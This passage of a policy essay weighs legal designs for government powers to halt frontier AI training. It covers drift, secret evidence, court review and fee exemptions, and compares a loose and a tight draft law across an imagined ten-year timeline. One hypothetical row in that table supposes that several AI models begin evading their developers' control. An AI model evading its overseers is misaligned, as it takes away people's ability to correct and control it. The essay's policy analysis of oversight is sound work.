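Even the more careful proposals are weak on duration. Officials could renew a final order under the FRONTIER Act every 90 days without limit, much as the energy secretary has done with his orders for the Michigan coal plant. The Act is stricter in that it would require new findings for each renewal. But officials may still prefer to renew, because they may be blamed for a disaster if they lift a halt too early, while few people will notice the benefits lost if they keep it too long.

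The monitoring is the part of the power most likely to drift from its purpose. To enforce a compute threshold, a government has to know who owns large clusters and roughly what they are doing. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing resources. One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. AI chips also do much ordinary work, so the records would reveal a lot about lawful research and business. Tax inspectors, police and trade negotiators would all find uses for them. The closest case is Poole council, which used a surveillance law to check a family's address, although it misused a power to watch people rather than a store of existing data. In the Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off*, a writer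 who has worked in fragile states for three decades reports seeing counter-terrorism surveillance "migrate toward political monitoring".

### Is AI more or less prone to drift?

Secret evidence makes abuse of a stop power harder to detect. Dean Ball, who wrote AI policy for the Trump administration, complains in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that the June shutdown left him no public text to analyse. He could not establish how serious the jailbreak was or what officials had asked Anthropic to do. He thinks officials made a technical judgement with little time or expertise, and with political prejudices about the company. A government may have good reason to hide the details of a working cyberattack, but the same secrecy would protect an official who had no evidence of one.

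Judges also tend to defer to presidents on foreign policy, which adds to the difficulty. Almost any advanced model has foreign users, staff or competitors, so a president could usually present a halt as a response to a foreign threat, as the government did in June.

Other features of AI should make drift less likely. The targets are few and can afford lawyers. Winter and Bullock estimate that Biden's proposed reporting rule would have applied to about five companies. Competitors can also support the target of an order, though they might stay silent because the order helps them. In the supply chain dispute, OpenAI and Microsoft both supported Anthropic's case, as Wiblin (2026) points out in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*

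Training compute is easier to measure than a threat to national security, but a compute threshold only determines which training runs the law covers. Someone still has to decide which of those runs are dangerous, and most of the room for drift is in that decision.

Serious disruption restrains a government only if people can see it. Customers noticed the June shutdown within hours, and the government reversed it within three weeks. A halt to training would attract much less attention, because nobody depends on a model before it exists. A power to stop training is therefore more prone to drift than a power to stop models already in use.

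### The supporters' replies

The investor Marc Andreessen accused supporters of AI regulation of wanting government control only until they got it. Wiblin, who has long called for public oversight, replies that someone can support a law letting a fire chief close streets for safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through. This analogy rebuts the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't show how the city would stop the chief, which is the harder problem for anyone writing the law.

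In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes letting the government block a model's release, but only over four listed risks, after third-party testing and with protection against political favouritism. He published the essay two days before the Commerce Department used export controls against his company, Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules to lock in its own dominance. The proposal covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. This exempts small companies, but a growing competitor would come under the rules just as it began to catch up.

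Winter and Bullock are more cautious. They want governments to collect information, test models and hire experts, but deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them to punish opponents or keep itself in power. They also admit that in a real emergency the executive might need to act against an AI company quickly and "without friction".

They answer the objection that regulators will start finding reasons to use a power once they have it. Leaving regulators incapable would be short-sighted, they say, and elected politicians should supervise them. But Congress has neglected its six-monthly reviews of emergencies, so that supervision looks unreliable. Their other reply is more convincing. They argue that a government that knows little about AI is likely to respond more heavily when it does act. The June shutdown fits this, because officials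 had no law designed for the problem.

### Why courts may offer little protection

The major questions doctrine requires clear authority from Congress. A law that explicitly let an official order a developer to stop training would provide that authority, even if the rest of the law were badly designed. The doctrine therefore protects developers mainly against improvised powers, such as the use of export controls to shut down an online service. Even against those powers, it has little support on the Supreme Court in cases involving foreign affairs.

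A fee for exemptions is more open to challenge, because the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished regulating from taxing in the tariff case. Six justices accepted that distinction, which did not depend on the major questions doctrine. If a law let a president grant exemptions "on terms he considers appropriate", a court could well rule that this did not allow him to take a share of a developer's revenue.

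That protection would not cover a fee that Congress explicitly authorised, or a promise to build a factory or support a policy, which is not a tax. The developer would also have little reason to sue, because defeating the fee might end its exemption too, whereas an importer that defeated the IEEPA tariffs could expect a refund.

### The danger of a power nobody can use

Strict limits can also fail because officials can turn to other laws. During the pandemic, British ministers avoided the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and used a law with weaker controls. Officials who found an AI law too demanding could likewise return to export controls.

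Training can also move faster than legal procedure, since a twelve-day run could finish before a court had read the first filings. Regulators can be slow to act too, as they were with the Boeing 737 MAX. A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* points out that one person holding the authority can abuse it, but sharing it among too many people makes it useless "in the very moments it is supposed to matter".

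### A loose draft and a tight one

Two invented laws make the choice more concrete. The loose one combines features of Section 232, the National Emergencies Act and the chip licences:

1. The president may halt the training or release of any AI model that he finds to threaten national security, including economic security.
2. A halt lasts a year, and he may renew it by publishing a notice.
3. He may exempt any developer on terms he considers appropriate.
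4. Developers must supply any information the government requests. The government may keep its evidence secret and use the information for any lawful purpose.

The tight one borrows from the FRONTIER Act, British and Canadian emergency law, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026):

1. A safety agency may halt a training run above 10^26 operations, or the use or release of the resulting model, if two independent evaluators find a serious risk of mass casualties from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Only Congress may change the threshold.
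2. In an emergency the agency may act first, but the halt lapses after 14 days without those findings.
3. Every halt ends after 60 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution extending it, for at most 180 days at a time.
4. The order must state what the developer has to fix. The agency must lift the halt once the evaluators confirm the repair.
5. The agency may use no other remedy, and nobody in government may accept money or any other benefit in return for an exemption.
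6. Officials may use the information they collect only to enforce this law. A judge must lead a public inquiry after every halt.

The table runs both through ten years of imaginary but plausible events.

| Year | Event | Loose draft | Tight draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests show that an unfinished model can help design a deadly virus | The president halts training that day | The agency halts training that day, and evaluators confirm the danger |
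| 2 | The developer fixes the problem | The president keeps the halt until the developer offers a share of its revenue | The agency lifts the halt |
| 3 | A cheap foreign model takes customers from American companies | The president blocks its release as a threat to economic security | The agency has no power to act |
| 4 | The foreign government offers to buy more American farm goods | The president lifts the ban as part of a trade deal | There is nothing to trade |
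| 5 | A new method produces equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation | The law already covers them | Congress takes 11 months to lower the threshold |
| 6 | Police want records of who rents large clusters | They get the records | The agency refuses |
| 7 | A developer whose chief executive criticised the president prepares a release | The president halts it on secret evidence | The agency could cause a 14-day delay, but evaluators find no danger |
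| 8 | Several models begin evading their developers' control, and nobody finds the cause for a year | The halt lasts as long as the president wants | One house demands concessions for its vote, and the halt lapses after 60 days |
| 9 | Congress reviews the law after the scare | It changes nothing | It abolishes the vote and lets the agency set the threshold |
| 10 | A new president takes office | He inherits the halt from year 7 | He inherits a looser law |

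The number of failures under each draft proves little, because a different choice of events would change it. The kind of failure is more useful. Under the loose draft, the president gains from most of the mistakes and has no reason to correct them. The tight draft fails publicly in years 5 and 8, which creates pressure to amend it, but the correction might come after a disaster.

The choice therefore depends partly on how likely and how permanent a year 8 disaster would be. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill most people could reasonably accept years of political abuse to prevent it, but others might fear the loose draft as much as uncontrolled AI if they think a government with that much control over AI could never be removed. Amodei leaves room for a stronger power later, if the most capable systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft.

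Two changes would make the tight draft safer without turning it into the loose one. One would let the agency lower the threshold for 90 days while Congress voted on a permanent figure. The other would let a court extend a halt if Congress failed to vote, as long as the evaluators still found a danger and the developer had a chance to reply.

The Year 9 row is the least speculative. In March 1933 Congress took about eight hours to extend the Trading with the Enemy Act to peacetime emergencies, and it set no end date. Legislators could broaden a narrow law just as fast if it failed in a crisis, so a law that works in an emergency may also be more likely to stay narrow.

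### Testing the proposed limits

The border wall emergency is evidence for requiring a vote after a fixed period, but France and Hungary are evidence against it, because their governments never lost such a vote. The requirement is worth having mainly when the president's party doesn't control Congress. The period should be measured in calendar days, so that House leaders can't stop the count as they did in 2025, and the halt on training should end if no vote is held.

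Numerical limits have worked best as caps that officials cannot change. Trump stayed within Section 122's caps on his replacement tariff, but he could remove the weight threshold for metal products because he had set it himself. Developers could also plan training runs to fall just below a threshold, as Nvidia did when it designed chips for China. Anthropic recommends reviewing the criteria every year and perhaps replacing the compute threshold with one based on what a model can do. A capability threshold would be harder to avoid, but it would give officials more room for interpretation.

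The tariff ruling supports limiting an emergency power to a closed list of tools, since the majority relied partly on what IEEPA's list left out. But importers paid the tariffs for a year before the list protected them, and it could not stop Trump from turning to other laws.

A ban on fees has a poor record on its own, since the ban on fees for export licences did not prevent the H200 tariff. A more effective ban would have to cover payments under any law, as well as shares and political favours. It should also let competitors sue, since the developer that pays has a reason not to report it. The best evidence for trying this is that reactor owners and aircraft makers normally cannot pay to avoid a safety order, and the powers to issue those orders have mostly stayed narrow.

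The same regulators support the case for independent technical findings. Section 232 shows what can happen without that independence. A department that answers to the president makes the finding, and nearly all the recent investigations found a threat. Anthropic suggests that the agency should be able to respond only to listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of serious danger, and not to its own view of the risk. The agency would normally have to ask a court for the remedy, and in an emergency a provisional order would lapse unless a court upheld it.

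This arrangement depends on evaluators who are competent and independent. Developers might choose lenient ones, so Anthropic proposes that the government rate evaluators and assign the best at random. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers' safety practices. But Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a rival plan from OpenAI, under which the evaluator could not block a release. Until enough evaluators exist, a rule requiring two of them might prevent the agency from acting. Expertise also may not be enough, since the Davis-Besse reactor's regulator had it and still delayed a shutdown to save the owner money.

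There is less evidence on limits to data reuse. An AI law could borrow from Parliament's response to the Poole case and require a court order before another agency sees the records. Deleting the records after a few years would help more, because a later government could not then reuse them.

Canada's compulsory inquiry produced a public account of the government's use of the Emergencies Act within about a year, although the requirement to hold one did not stop the government from invoking the Act. Except for sanctions emergencies, American presidents have largely stopped sending the required reports on emergencies they declare. An inquiry into the use of a power to stop AI training should therefore start automatically, have access to the secret evidence, and be led by someone the president cannot dismiss.

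None of these limits will do much if officials can halt the same model under a looser law. The FRONTIER Act's clause against this would still let the Commerce Department use export controls by giving a different reason. A stronger clause would cover any federal order whose main effect is to stop a model's training or release, whatever the stated reason. Congress would then have to write exceptions for ordinary sanctions and court orders, and each exception could also drift from its purpose.
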